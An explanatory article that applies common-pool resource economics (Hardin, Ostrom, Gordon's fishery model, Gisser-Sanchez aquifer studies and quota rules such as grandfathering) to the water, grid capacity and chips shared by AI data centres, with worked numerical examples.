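# Sharing limited water, grid capacity and computing power among AI data centres: what the economics of common-pool resources shows

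## The shared resources that AI data centres use

A data centre is a building full of computer servers. Data centres that train and run AI systems use a great deal of electricity, and many also use water for cooling. In 2024, the developers of 101 data centres in three Malaysian states, most of them in Johor in the south, asked for a combined 808 million litres of treated water a day. The authorities approved 142 million. The chairman of the national water regulator said the supply was insufficient, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 18% of data centres’ request for water approved last year* (2025). Malaysiakini points out that this water comes from the public system that households use for drinking and cooking.

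Johor's chief minister gave newer figures in November 2026 (*Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). Developers of 19 data centres had applied for 73 million litres of treated water a day, and the state had approved 21 million. These figures and the earlier ones cover different sets of projects, so they do not show a trend. The approved amount is about 1 per cent of the 2,034 million litres that Johor treats each day, and even the full 73 million would have been less than 4 per cent. The scarce resource seems to be the treated water that existing users leave unused.

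Competing AI developers that share a fixed supply of cooling water, grid capacity or AI chips may overuse it, because each has reason to take more than is good for the group. Economists and political scientists studied this problem long before AI data centres existed, mostly in fisheries, pastures and groundwater basins. Elinor Ostrom traces her work back to an overdrawn groundwater basin in California in *Beyond Markets and States*, her 2009 Nobel lecture in economics.

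### Power, cooling and units

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and chips break down if they get too hot, so a data centre needs cooling as well as power. Evaporating water is a common cooling method, according to Chatham House's *AI water usage requires governments to rethink their approach to water* (2026). The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that 97 per cent of that water in the United States comes from municipal systems. The main alternative is a closed loop, which circulates a mixture of water and glycol through sealed pipes. It needs far less water but costs more to install and run, according to the Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District's *Data Center Trends in Metro Atlanta and Considerations for Local Communities*.

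Cooling also uses power, about 30 per cent of a data centre's total by the Atlanta planners' estimate. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that dry cooling, which uses no water, takes more power than evaporative cooling. A developer who is short of water can therefore often use more electricity instead, which shifts the shortage to the grid.

Engineers measure power in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. One megawatt supplies about 650 homes. A small data centre today draws about 50 MW, and the largest proposed around Atlanta would draw at least 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW). A megawatt is a rate, like litres per second, so a limit in megawatts applies at every moment.

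American water utilities measure water in million gallons per day (MGD). One MGD is about 3.8 million litres a day, so Johor's 21 million litres a day is about 5.5 MGD. A utility's peak-day capacity is the most it can treat and deliver in one day. Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a source, and it strains the pipes. Consumption is the part of the withdrawal that does not come back, mostly because it evaporates, which leaves less in the river for people downstream. Han and colleagues estimate that data centres consume about three-quarters of what they withdraw, compared with roughly an eighth for other customers of public systems.

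Computing power, or compute, has two common measures. One is the number of accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). The other is the number of operations they perform, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day. Ten thousand such chips running continuously for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10^25.

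Requests for water and power are a poor guide to what developers need, because they cost little to make. The water request for one speculative project near Atlanta fell from 9 million gallons a day with evaporative cooling to 0.39 million with a closed loop. In Ohio, data-centre customers' requests for power from the utility AEP Ohio fell from 30 GW in the summer of 2025 to 5.6 GW by early 2026. Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, attributes much of that fall to new rules meant to weed out speculative projects. The 808 million litres requested in Malaysia may well include some speculative demand too.

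### Four kinds of good

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if someone can keep outsiders or non-payers away from it at reasonable cost. Paul Samuelson distinguished private goods from public goods in 1954, James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom named the common-pool resource in 1977.

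| | Exclusion is cheap | Exclusion is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: a book, a small plot of land | Common-pool resource: a fishing ground, an aquifer |
| Non-rival | Club good: a subscription television channel | Public good: national defence, sunlight |

Schlager (2007) defines common-pool resources by costly exclusion and "subtractability" (rivalry), and treats each as a separate difficulty for whoever manages the resource. Managers must decide who may use it and how much each user may take. A public good has only the first difficulty because, as Dietz and Ostrom (2002) explain in *The Drama of the Commons*, one person's use leaves no less for others. Sunlight on one field, for example, doesn't dim the next. Public goods that people have to produce are hard to fund, while common-pool resources face both this problem and overuse.

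Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, belong in the bottom row because copying them takes nothing away from the original. Water, power and chips are rival at least some of the time.

### Open access and resources with rules

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the best-known argument about shared resources in his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". He described a pasture open to everyone, where a herder who adds an animal keeps all the gain but shares the damage to the grass with everyone who grazes there. Suppose the animal earns its owner 100 and costs the ten herders 300 in lost grazing, split equally. The owner bears 30 of that loss and comes out 70 ahead, while the group as a whole loses 200. Every herder has the same incentive, so the herd grows well past what the pasture can feed. On this view, only private ownership or outside coercion can prevent the ruin.

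Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the standard correction to Hardin's argument. Hardin's pasture is open access, meaning that no rule limits who may graze there or how many animals they may bring. Ostrom showed in 1990 that people who share real pastures, inshore fisheries and irrigation systems mostly do have such rules, often of their own making, and that some of these arrangements have lasted for centuries. She also listed design principles that the lasting ones tend to share. A common-pool resource is a kind of good, and it can exist with or without rules on its use, so Hardin's arithmetic applies only when the resource is also open access. Ostrom's cases show that users can govern a shared resource themselves, but not whether a handful of rival companies would.

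Texas has both nearly open and restricted access to groundwater. Under the rule of capture, landowners may pump the groundwater beneath their property, so anyone who can afford to buy land has nearly open access. Over the Edwards Aquifer, near San Antonio, pumpers need permits. KSAT's *The impact of billion dollar data centers in water stressed Medina County* (2025) reports that data centres there are expected to take over existing water rights.

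Permits do little to protect a shared resource if nobody adds up how much they allow in total. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament in October 2026 that state governments sometimes get excited about data centres and "don't calculate how much water is actually available" (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). If an authority approves each applicant in turn with no total in mind, the resource is effectively open access, even though users need permits.

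### Three kinds of limit

Physical differences between common-pool resources affect how users can share them. In *All CPRs Are Not Created Equal*, Blomquist, Schlager and Tang (1991) classified these resources by whether their units move and whether they have storage. Groundwater mostly stays in place and can be stored, while fish move and a fishery has no storage. Irrigation water also moves, though a reservoir may store some of it. For the resources that AI data centres use, storage matters more than movement.

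An aquifer is a stock of water held in rock or sand, which rain and rivers slowly refill. Overuse means pumping out more than this recharge year after year. Because the stock is large, decades can pass before a well runs dry. Shaw Local's *Yorkville says higher water bills not related to data centers* (2025) cites state geologists' studies that found the aquifer at Yorkville, a town outside Chicago, is losing water at twice the rate of replenishment. Each year at that pace removes a year's recharge from the stock. Undoing ten years of it would take ten years without any pumping, if the rock refills as readily as before. *Securing Illinois’ Groundwater Future*, from Chicago's regional planning agency, CMAP, reports that the St Peter sandstone, once a plentiful source in the same region, has lost its water in some areas and no longer supplies drinking water there. Towns and industry had been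 pumping for more than a century before data centres arrived.

Pipes, treatment plants and power grids provide capacity that renews every hour. Users can overload them, but heavy use today does not reduce the capacity available tomorrow. Apart from what batteries can store, power capacity left unused at three in the morning cannot help meet demand at five in the afternoon. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons of water a day, possibly more than the whole surplus there. A representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water", but Han and colleagues present the case as a lack of spare capacity rather than an empty reservoir.

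Overuse of a grid can be defined fairly exactly as load above the reliability standard. AEP Ohio (2025) described its tests for this in a letter to its data-centre customers. Its planners added the proposed load to a computer model of the network, then removed each line and transformer in turn and checked whether the loss would push any other equipment past its thermal limit. They repeated this with two failures in sequence, letting the system adjust in between, and also checked the voltages. A load that fails any of these tests is too large, even if the grid could serve it on an ordinary day. None of the 36 sites in the study, which total about 13,000 MW of load, can have reliable service until a new transmission project opens around the end of 2031. The study assumed that there would be enough power stations. Planners track that separate limit through the reserve margin, which is the generating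 capacity above expected peak demand, as a percentage of that demand.

Accelerators are durable and privately owned. Running a chip does not use it up, and it stays in service for some years, until it wears out or better chips replace it. The supply of new chips is limited. According to Chatham House, more than 90 per cent of advanced semiconductors come from Taiwan, and a new chip factory takes years to build, so for a few years at a time buyers compete for an output that can grow only slowly.

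Overuse of chips could therefore mean hoarding or crowding out, but not depletion. A firm hoards when it buys chips it does not need so that rivals cannot have them. Crowding out happens when large orders leave universities and smaller firms with none. It is a doubtful example of overuse, though, because a firm that outbids the others pays the market price for everything it takes, whereas Hardin's herder leaves nine-tenths of the damage to the neighbours. Complaints about such a firm are more likely to concern fairness or market power than waste.

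The limit on a shared resource can be natural, legal or a matter of infrastructure, and the Chicago suburbs face all three. The sandstone aquifer recharges at a naturally limited rate. Lake Michigan, the obvious replacement, holds far more water than the suburbs could use, but federal rules restrict withdrawals, as the Illinois State Water Survey's *Northeastern Illinois* explains. Yorkville also cannot use the lake without new infrastructure, a project shared with two neighbouring towns and first estimated at $300 million. Money and time can lift an infrastructure limit, and a legislature can quickly change a legal one. The ceiling on total computing power that some researchers have proposed would be a legal limit that does not correspond to a natural one.

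### Where each resource belongs in the table

An aquifer is clearly a common-pool resource. Water that one user pumps is unavailable to others, and it is hard to keep people out because anyone with a drill and land above the aquifer can reach the water. Meters and permits make it easier to limit access, and a permit that its holder can sell resembles private property.

Treated water and grid power are harder to classify. A utility can refuse a connection, and AEP Ohio for a time stopped signing up new data centres in central Ohio. Exclusion is therefore physically easy, although many utilities have a legal duty to serve whoever applies. Rivalry varies with the weather. On a mild night, one customer can use another megawatt without leaving less for anyone else, so the grid behaves like a club good. On the hottest afternoon of the year, that megawatt may be one that another customer has to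 do without. Reliability is close to a public good among connected customers, because a blackout affects them all, however carefully each one uses power.

Garrido-Merchán counts both compute and energy among the layers of AI that people can hold in common, although most people would call an accelerator a private good. The article cites publicly funded pools of computing time such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe. The disagreement is partly about words, because Garrido-Merchán defines a commons as anything over which a group holds the decision rights, whatever type of good it is. The same article describes frontier compute as highly rival. Its definition of a commons can include a public supercomputer but excludes a company's own cluster. The public supercomputer still has part of the common-pool problem, since an hour used by one research team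 is unavailable to others. Ostrom included mainframe computers among her examples of common-pool resources, along with fishing grounds and irrigation canals.

Paniagua (2020), in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, objects to treating excludability and rivalry as permanent features of a good. The objection seems right for water and power, because a meter, a permit or a heatwave is enough to change which type of good they are. It has less force for a chip in a locked building, where excluding outsiders costs almost nothing and would continue to unless a government intervened.

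## Why separate users take too much, and how large the loss is

Hardin's story of the herder explains why each user of an open pasture takes too much, but it can't be used to work out how much the group loses. Economists had a model for that 14 years before Hardin's essay. In 1951 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island for the government. He found that many more fishermen were setting many more traps, but the lobster catch had not risen in years and the fishermen earned little. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, trace how he turned these findings into a theory.

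Gordon (1954) argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that what people called overfishing was really a failure of the sea to yield rent, which is the value of a resource above the cost of using it. A fisherman deciding whether to join a fishery looks at the average catch of the boats already there, because that is roughly what he can expect. The group gains less than that, because others would have caught some of his fish. Boats keep coming until the average catch only just covers the cost of a boat and nobody earns any rent. Gordon thought the same would happen in oil production, hunting and trapping.

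### A model with n users

Let n users share a resource. One of them takes x units, and all of them together take X. Each unit brings in a − bX and costs c to take. Here a is the return on a unit when hardly anyone is using the resource, and b is the amount by which each unit taken lowers the return on every unit. One user's net gain is

x(a − bX) − cx

With a − c = 120 and b = 1, this comes to x(120 − X). A single owner would maximise X(120 − X) by choosing a total of 60, which gives a rent of 60 × 60 = 3,600.

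Suppose two users share the resource and start from this best total, taking 30 each and earning 1,800 each. If one of them raises its take to 45, the total becomes 75 and every unit yields 45 instead of 60. That user now earns 2,025, a gain of 225, while the other earns 1,350, a loss of 450. The other user then has a reason to take more too. They settle at 40 each, where neither can gain by changing its take alone (a Nash equilibrium). Each then earns 1,600, less than the 1,800 it earned at the start.

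A user who expects the others to take Y in total does best by taking (120 − Y)/2. If all n users are alike, each ends up taking 120/(n + 1). The total is then 2n/(n + 1) times the best total, and the rent is 4n/(n + 1)² times the highest possible rent.

| Users | Total taken | Rent | Share of possible rent lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3,600 | 0% |
| 2 | 80 | 3,200 | 11% |
| 3 | 90 | 2,700 | 25% |
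| 5 | 100 | 2,000 | 44% |
| 11 | 110 | 1,100 | 69% |
| Open access | 120 | 0 | 100% |

The row for five users shows Gordon's distinction between average and marginal return. When the users take 100 units in total, one more unit still earns whoever takes it about 20. But it also lowers the return on each of the other 100 units by 1, so the group loses about 80.

FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, applies the same model to fishing boats and also finds that open access leads to twice the best number. The doubling depends on returns falling in a straight line as boats are added. In Gordon's own equations, returns fall along a curve, because the fish population shrinks as the catch grows and the catch depends on both the fishing effort and the population. If the first boat in an untouched fishery would catch fish worth four times its cost, solving those equations gives three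 times the best amount of fishing under open access. If the fish would be worth nine times the boat's cost, the result is four times the best amount. Some real fleets seem to have been much too large. According to 1994 estimates from The Economist that FAO cites, Norway could have cut its fleet by two-thirds, and Iceland and the European Community theirs by 40 per cent, and still have caught as many fish.

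### A resource shared by a few large firms

A small group does better than a large one because each member bears more of the harm it causes. If two equal firms share a resource, each bears half of any fall in returns it causes, while each of eleven firms would bear only an eleventh. A few very large AI developers with a water source to themselves would therefore overuse it much less than many small users would. This advantage depends on the group staying small, since adding a third firm to two raises the loss from 11 to 25 per cent even if it behaves just like the others.

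A firm that holds back on its own achieves little, because its rivals respond by taking more. If one of two firms cuts its take from 40 to 30, the other's best response is to go from 40 to 45, which undoes half of the saving. With four rivals, their responses undo 80 per cent of it. FAO points out that each user's best take depends on how much the others take, so the commons is not quite the prisoner's dilemma that economists often describe, in which taking more is the best choice whatever the others do.

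How much a firm takes also depends on what it expects other firms to do. Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler pointed out in 1983 that a user might expect rivals to react. In the example with two firms, a firm that expects its rival to match every unit it takes will choose 30, and if both firms expect this, they reach the best total without any agreement. Two companies that have dealt with each other for years might come to expect matching, but companies racing to build the same product might equally expect a rival to take whatever they leave.

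The model counts only what the users earn, so it understates the loss if other people depend on the same source. Suppose each unit taken also causes harm worth 20 to people outside the group. The best total falls to 50, which is worth 2,500 after subtracting the harm. Two firms still take 80, because they do not bear the harm, and the net value is 1,600, so the loss rises from 11 to 36 per cent. Five firms take 100, and the harm to outsiders cancels out everything the firms earn.

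### An aquifer where management gains almost nothing

A fishery model like this one has no memory, so the return on each unit depends only on how much users take now. An aquifer stores water, and what farmers pump this year affects what they pay to pump for decades. In 1980 Micha Gisser and David Sanchez compared unregulated pumping with the best possible management of an aquifer in the Pecos basin in New Mexico. They expressed the aquifer as a single equation:

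AS dH/dt = R − (1 − α)W

H is the height of the water table, the level below which water fills the rock, and dH/dt is the rate at which it rises or falls. A is the area of the aquifer. S is its storativity, the fraction of the rock's volume that drains out as water when the table drops, so AS is the amount of water the aquifer releases for each foot the table falls. R is the natural recharge, W is the total farmers pump, and α is the fraction of irrigation water that seeps back down. Farmers therefore remove a net (1 − α)W, and the table falls whenever this is more than R.

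In the model, farmers also want less water when it costs more, and water costs more to pump when the table is lower, because the pumps have to lift it further. Without regulation, farmers pump until another unit of water is worth only what it costs them to lift that day. A manager would also count the higher lifting costs that today's pumping causes for everyone later.

*Is the gain from a groundwater management policy insignificant?* (Martin, 2011) gives the figures for the Pecos basin, with volumes in acre-feet. An acre-foot is the water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,230 cubic metres. The aquifer releases 135,000 acre-feet for each foot the water table falls. It receives 173,000 acre-feet a year, and 27 per cent of the water pumped seeps back. The water table starts at 3,400 feet above sea level, where lifting an acre-foot costs $6 in the dollars of the time, and each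 foot it falls adds 3.5 cents to that cost.

Martin calculates that in the long run the water table settles at 1,525 feet without management and at 1,538 feet with the best management, a difference of 13 feet after a fall of nearly 1,900. Feinerman and Knapp (1983), two agricultural economists who studied a Californian basin, read the Pecos calculations as showing no benefit from management.

### Why the gain is so small

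Each farmer in the Pecos basin does little harm to the others. In the first year farmers pump about 451,000 acre-feet and the water table drops by 1.2 feet, which adds 4 cents to the cost of lifting each acre-foot. Pumping one extra acre-foot costs all the farmers together less than 9 cents a year from then on. Gisser and Sanchez used an interest rate of 10 per cent, which makes that yearly cost equal to about 85 cents today. If farmers had to pay 85 cents for each acre-foot, they would pump only about 0.6 per cent less. The water was worth an average of about $69 per acre-foot to them, after the cost of lifting it.

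Farmers ignore the future cost of 85 cents because there are about 500 of them, and each bears only a fraction of a cent. Ignoring it does little damage because the aquifer is so large. Esteban and Albiac, in *Groundwater and Ecosystems Damages*, add that a larger aquifer delays the harm, so discounting at the interest rate reduces its present value. On the Pecos figures, the water table would take about 1,100 years to move halfway to its final level.

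This result differs from the table above, where eleven users already lose most of the rent, because returns fall for a different reason. In the fishery model, an extra unit is worth less only because the total take has risen. For a Pecos farmer, each additional acre-foot on the same field adds less to the crop, so the farmer has a reason to stop whatever others take. Land ownership also limits how many farmers can take water.

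In *Groundwater Management Competitive Solutions*, Alfranca lists other assumptions the result depends on. The aquifer has vertical sides and, in effect, no bottom. Water moves through it instantly, so all wells share one water level. Recharge, energy prices, demand and irrigation technology never change. The lack of a bottom seems the least realistic of these assumptions, since the model lets the water table fall by more than a third of a mile.

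### Similar storage, different result

Feinerman and Knapp applied a similar model to Kern County, California. The aquifer there releases 129,000 acre-feet per foot of decline, almost the same as in the Pecos basin. They found that groundwater was worth $853 per irrigated acre without management and $969 with it, a gain of about 14 per cent. (Their abstract puts all the gains below 10 per cent, which does not fit these figures unless it measures them against a wider base.)

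The aquifers are about equally large, so size alone cannot explain the gap. Kern County's farmers want far more water. On the paper's figures, they would pump about 2.8 million acre-feet in the first year, six times as much as in the Pecos basin, and the water table would drop nearly 11 feet. Lifting water also costs more per foot there, and farmers respond more strongly to its price. As a result, the water table gets halfway to its final level in about 21 years, soon enough to matter to people pumping now. The important factor is the aquifer's size relative to how much people use it.

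The interest rate matters nearly as much. At 3 per cent, management in Kern County is worth $325 an acre, but at 7 per cent only $56. Gisser and Sanchez used 10 per cent, which is unfavourable to any policy that saves water for later.

Gains elsewhere are mostly modest. Alfranca reports 0.3 per cent for the Ogallala aquifer under the Great Plains and 10 per cent for Yolo County in California. Roumasset and Wada (2012), in *The Economics of Groundwater*, report gains of 0.28 to 4 per cent in basins that resemble the original model. The gains rise to as much as 17 per cent if demand keeps growing, because water saved now will be worth more later. For Honolulu's aquifer, the gain is 6.6 per cent, or $407 million.

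### Pumpers who think ahead

Gisser and Sanchez assumed that farmers ignore the future. Later economists, beginning with Donald Negri in 1989, studied pumpers who plan ahead and know that their rivals do too. These pumpers might set a schedule in advance and keep to it, or they might adjust their pumping as the water level changes. In the second case, they have less reason to save water, because a higher water table makes pumping cheaper for rivals, who respond by taking more.

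This effect is tiny in a large aquifer. Santiago Rubio and Begoña Casino modelled both kinds of behaviour in 2001 and still got the Gisser-Sanchez result. In Martin's figures for the Texas High Plains, which treat seven counties as the pumpers, the best management would leave the water table about 5 feet higher than pumping without foresight. Pumpers who plan ahead and keep to a schedule gain about 10 inches of those 5 feet. If they react to each other instead, they gain half an inch less.

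When pumpers follow fixed schedules, foresight closes a fraction of the gap equal to one divided by the number of pumpers. It closes a seventh of the gap for seven counties and would close half for two firms. As in the fishery model, a small group conserves more of the resource because each member expects to get back more of what it saves.

It is unclear whether real pumpers behave strategically. Edwards and Guilfoos (2020), in *The Economics of Groundwater Governance Institutions Across the Globe*, say that the field evidence is still too limited to tell and that the game-theoretic model does not seem to fit behaviour in the laboratory. They assume that pumpers under open access are short-sighted rather than strategic.

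### Running dry, drought and new arrivals

In 1993, Bill Provencher and Oscar Burt described three ways pumpers harm each other. Gisser and Sanchez had modelled one of these, the higher lifting cost. Provencher and Burt called another the stock externality. Water in a limited aquifer goes to whoever pumps it first, so a farmer who leaves some for next year may find it gone. This effect matters a lot in an aquifer that may run dry within the life of a well, but can't matter much in one with no bottom.

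Their third kind of harm is the loss of insurance. Groundwater is most valuable in a drought, when rivers are low, and everyone who draws it down in a wet year leaves less protection for the others. Only one of the Kern County calculations tested this, and it found almost no effect. When Feinerman and Knapp let river supplies vary at random from year to year, the gain from management rose from $116 to $117 an acre. Their model treats the loss from a shortage as gradual, as it is for a farmer who can lose part of a crop in a dry year and carry on. Insurance would be worth more to a user who has to shut down when the water stops.

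Martin objects that land ownership does not keep new users out, because owners of land above a large aquifer can switch from rain-fed to irrigated crops. If they switch whenever irrigation pays better, their entry uses up all the rent, as in Gordon's fishery. In her Pecos calculation, 500 farmers earn nothing in the long run, while a water agency that controlled both pumping and entry would earn $8.7 million a year.

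Only about $0.1 million of this gain comes from the higher water table, while $8.6 million comes from buying less irrigation equipment. The model holds total demand the same however many farmers there are, so the agency does best with a single farmer and saves the $17,233 that each of the other 499 would have spent on equipment. Martin also chose the equipment cost so that 500 farmers would earn exactly zero. Her calculation is better evidence that free entry wastes equipment than that it drains aquifers. It does suggest that a limit on pumping alone could leave much of the waste in place if users spend money competing for the water within the limit.

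### Wells that are close together

The bathtub assumption hides the harm that neighbours do to each other. A working well lowers the water table around it in a cone shape, and the cones of nearby wells overlap. Edwards and Guilfoos model this by giving each landowner a separate tank, with water leaking between tanks at a rate that depends on the rock. If the rock lets almost no water through, each owner has, in effect, a private supply and a good reason to look after it. In loose gravel, water moves easily, and a neighbour can draw off what the owner saves.

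Roumasset and Wada report that Nicholas Brozović and colleagues measured the bathtub model's error in 2010. In a Montana aquifer of 60,000 acres, the model understates the effect of pumping by only 2 per cent at half a mile from the well. In the 790,000-acre Roswell basin of New Mexico, the true effect at that distance could be three times what the model implies. At the well itself, it could be six times what the model implies, although the pumper bears most of that harm.

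The bathtub model is therefore least reliable for large aquifers, which are also the ones where Gisser and Sanchez found no reason to intervene. A huge aquifer can still run dry beneath a small group of wells. The right response would then be local, such as spacing the wells further apart, and a limit for the whole basin might not prevent the shortage.

### Damage to wetlands and rivers

Pumping can also harm people who have no wells. Edwards and Guilfoos list drying streams, sinking land and seawater entering the aquifer among the possible effects. When land sinks, the rock beneath it compacts and may never hold as much water again.

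Esteban and Albiac studied two aquifers in La Mancha, Spain, where pumping had dried up 80 kilometres of the upper Guadiana river and its wetlands. They valued the ecosystem damage at 5 euro cents for each cubic metre pumped beyond recharge, a rough figure they derived from a survey of how much people value the wetlands. They then compared three cases over 30 years. In the first, farmers ignore all harm to others. In the second, farmers take account of the higher pumping costs they cause each other. In the third, they also count the ecosystem damage.

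| Value over 30 years, million euros | Western La Mancha | Eastern La Mancha |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers ignore all harm | 430 | 810 |
| They count lifting costs | 1,500 | 1,150 |
| They count lifting costs and ecosystem damage | 1,790 | 1,280 |

Although the paper also considers ecosystems, lifting costs alone account for between 70 and 80 per cent of the gain in both aquifers. Gisser and Sanchez had found that part of the gain to be close to zero. The western aquifer is much smaller relative to its use, releasing less than a quarter as much water per metre of decline as the Pecos aquifer, and it can run out. If farmers ignore all harm, pumping grows to a cubic kilometre a year, nearly three times the natural recharge, and irrigation collapses in year 12. When a model allows a small aquifer to run out, management can more than triple the aquifer's value, even without counting any benefit to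 wetlands.

### When management is worth its cost

It costs money to agree on, monitor and enforce limits on use. Roumasset and Wada argue that open access can be the best arrangement while water is plentiful, because any rules would cost more than they save. As demand grows, an association of users may become worth its cost, and later perhaps a water market. Many places have not reached that point. Edwards and Guilfoos cite a 2012 estimate that recharge exceeds pumping in 80 per cent of the world's aquifers.

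The gains are largest if the source is small relative to its use, if it can run out or suffer permanent damage, if demand is growing, and if outsiders bear part of the harm. A cluster of data centres on a small aquifer could meet all of these conditions. Pumping five million gallons a day removes about 5,600 acre-feet a year. If none of that water seeped back, the water table would fall by half an inch a year in an aquifer with as much storage as the Pecos basin's, and by 2 feet a year in one with a fiftieth of that storage. If the wells were all on one site, their cones of depression would overlap and the nearest neighbours would notice the drop sooner.

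Data centres can also respond differently from farms. The Gisser-Sanchez result depends on demand reacting little to price, and Alfranca cites later work in which it fails once farmers can choose more efficient irrigation. A data centre can switch to closed-loop or dry cooling, so a limit or a charge could save a lot of water, though at a cost. The rules should also cost little, since a handful of large sites is easy to meter. In eastern La Mancha, about 1,000 farmers agreed on limits, but the attempt failed in the west, where there were around 70,000.

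A high interest rate may weaken the case for limiting water use, because it reduces the present value of water saved for later. An AI company that expects to replace its chips within a few years, and to gain a lot from moving early, has little reason to value water two decades from now. A town that will still be using the aquifer then has more reason to, so the two could disagree about whether a limit is worthwhile even if they agree on all the facts about the aquifer.

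Most data centres in the United States, however, depend on public water systems. The Gisser-Sanchez model does not apply to a system that is short of capacity on the hottest days, because there is no stock to save. Suppose that a system can deliver 40 million gallons on such a day and its customers already want all of it, including 2 million for a data centre. The data centre then asks for another million, and the utility cuts everyone's supply in proportion. The data centre now receives 2.93 million gallons, so it has gained 93 per cent of the extra million it asked for, and the other customers have lost the same amount.

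The data centre in this example has almost no reason to hold back, even though it is the only one in town. The reassuring result for two or three firms holds only if they have the source to themselves. On a public system they share it with thousands of households, and each firm's reason to hold back depends on the fraction of the shortage that falls on it. A limit on peak-day use would be worth most in towns with little spare capacity and would only add costs elsewhere.

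Managing several water sources together can be worth more than managing each one well separately. Roumasset and Wada estimate that joint management of two neighbouring aquifers on the Hawaiian island of Oahu would add $4.7 billion, or 65 per cent, to their value under separate management. The Honolulu aquifer could refill for 40 years while users drew on the other one. They also found that, for one of the two aquifers, starting to recycle wastewater immediately was 3.7 per cent worse than managing the groundwater well and never recycling, because cheap groundwater was still available. A rule requiring every new data centre to use recycled water could be wasteful for the same reason where groundwater is still plentiful.

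## Ways to divide a fixed budget

A cap limits the total that users may take, and a quota is one user's share of the cap. Some ways of dividing the cap into quotas waste much of the resource's value even if the cap is right, and the choice also decides who profits.

Suppose that three users, A, B and C, share 12 units of water a day. When a user already has q units, a little more water is worth 12 − q per unit to A, 12 − 2q to B and 6 − q to C. If water were free and unlimited, A would take 12 units and B and C would take 6 each, because any more would be worth nothing to them. Together they would take 24 units, twice the budget.

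| Rule | A gets | B gets | C gets | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served (A first) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Equal quotas | 4 | 4 | 4 | 88 |
| Half of past use | 6 | 3 | 3 | 94.5 |
| Auction or trade | 7.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 97.2 |

### First come, first served

If A arrives first, it takes all 12 units, which are worth 6 each on average, or 72 in total. The last unit is worth almost nothing to A, while B would value its first at nearly 12. The total rises to 90 if B comes first and A second, but falls to 54 if B and C have both taken all they want before A arrives. The rule is easy to run because the authority needs to know only when each user applied.

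Allocating by order of arrival also gives people a reason to apply early for more than they need. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reports that large electricity users were asking to connect 438 GW in Texas in June 2026, almost 90 per cent of it for data centres. A later total of 474 GW was more than five times the grid's record peak demand, according to Utility Dive, and experts suspect that many of the requests are speculative or duplicates. An authority can instead rank applicants by something other than arrival. Latitude Media describes a proposal to US regulators to let data centres jump the queue if they accept curtailment, a cut in power ordered when supply is short.

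Under prior appropriation, users hold lasting legal rights to water, ranked by order of arrival. In a drought, the holder of the oldest right receives its full amount before the next holder gets anything. *Appropriation as Agrarianism* (Schorr, 2005) recounts how Colorado became the first American state to adopt this rule for all its surface water, after a court decision in 1882. The rule gives senior holders security, which encouraged them to invest in canals, but leaves junior holders with nearly all the risk of shortage.

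How much water each user gets also depends on location, because users return some of the water they take. Blumberg (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Water Allocation Institutions and Economic Efficiency*, models two users on one river. Suppose the river carries 60 units, the senior user has a right to 60, and the upstream user returns a quarter of what it takes. If the senior user is upstream, it takes 60 units and returns 15, which the junior user can then take. If the senior user is downstream, the junior user must let all 60 units pass and gets nothing.

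### Equal quotas and proportional cuts

To set equal quotas, the authority needs only a list of users. Equal quotas favour small users, and they waste value because, with equal quotas, a little more water would be worth 8 per unit to A but only 2 to C. A company might also register two subsidiaries to collect two quotas, so the authority has to decide what counts as one user.

A proportional, or pro-rata, cut gives each user the same fraction of an earlier amount. Halving each user's past use does better than equal quotas in this example because past use is a rough guide to how much each user values the water. But it requires records of past use and rewards users who were wasteful before the cut.

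In Blumberg's simulations of rivers with 3 to 36 users, both equal and proportional sharing produced more value on average than prior appropriation when users could not trade. The gap widened as the number of users grew. Blumberg also cites some field evidence for sharing, from a 2018 study by Ji and Cobourn of irrigation districts, where farmers pool their rights and divide the water by shares. These farmers planted more high-value, drought-sensitive crops, and their profits were about 6 per cent higher than profits in areas with similar seniority but no pooling.

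### Grandfathering

An authority that makes quotas proportional to past use, and keeps them that way, is grandfathering. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, write the rule as

A = γH

where H is a user's past use, A is its quota and γ is a fraction that the authority can lower over time. In the example, γ is one half. Established users do well out of this, while newcomers get nothing unless the authority has set some aside or they can buy permits.

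Users who expect the rule have a reason to take more water before it takes effect. Suppose C doubles its use from 6 units to 12 in the year the authority will use as its baseline. C's quota then rises from 3 units to 4.8, and the quotas of A and B shrink. If all three users double their use, their quotas stay the same and they have wasted the extra water.

Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, argue that this race can cause more overuse than if no regulation were expected. The European Union announced its carbon market in 2001 and based the first permits, issued in 2005, on emissions from 2001 to 2004, so firms may have had a reason to pollute more in those years. In a simulation using satellite data on 4,898 high-seas fishing firms, the expectation of grandfathering substantially reduced fish stocks before any market opened.

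An earlier baseline removes this incentive if nobody expected the cap at the time and somebody was measuring use. Costello and Grainger doubt that either condition often holds now. Their alternative, "reverse grandfathering", gives more free permits to firms that took less before the market began. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of the rule's environmental uses, also finds that grandfathering removes the incentive to cut back early, but adds that it may sometimes be the only workable rule.

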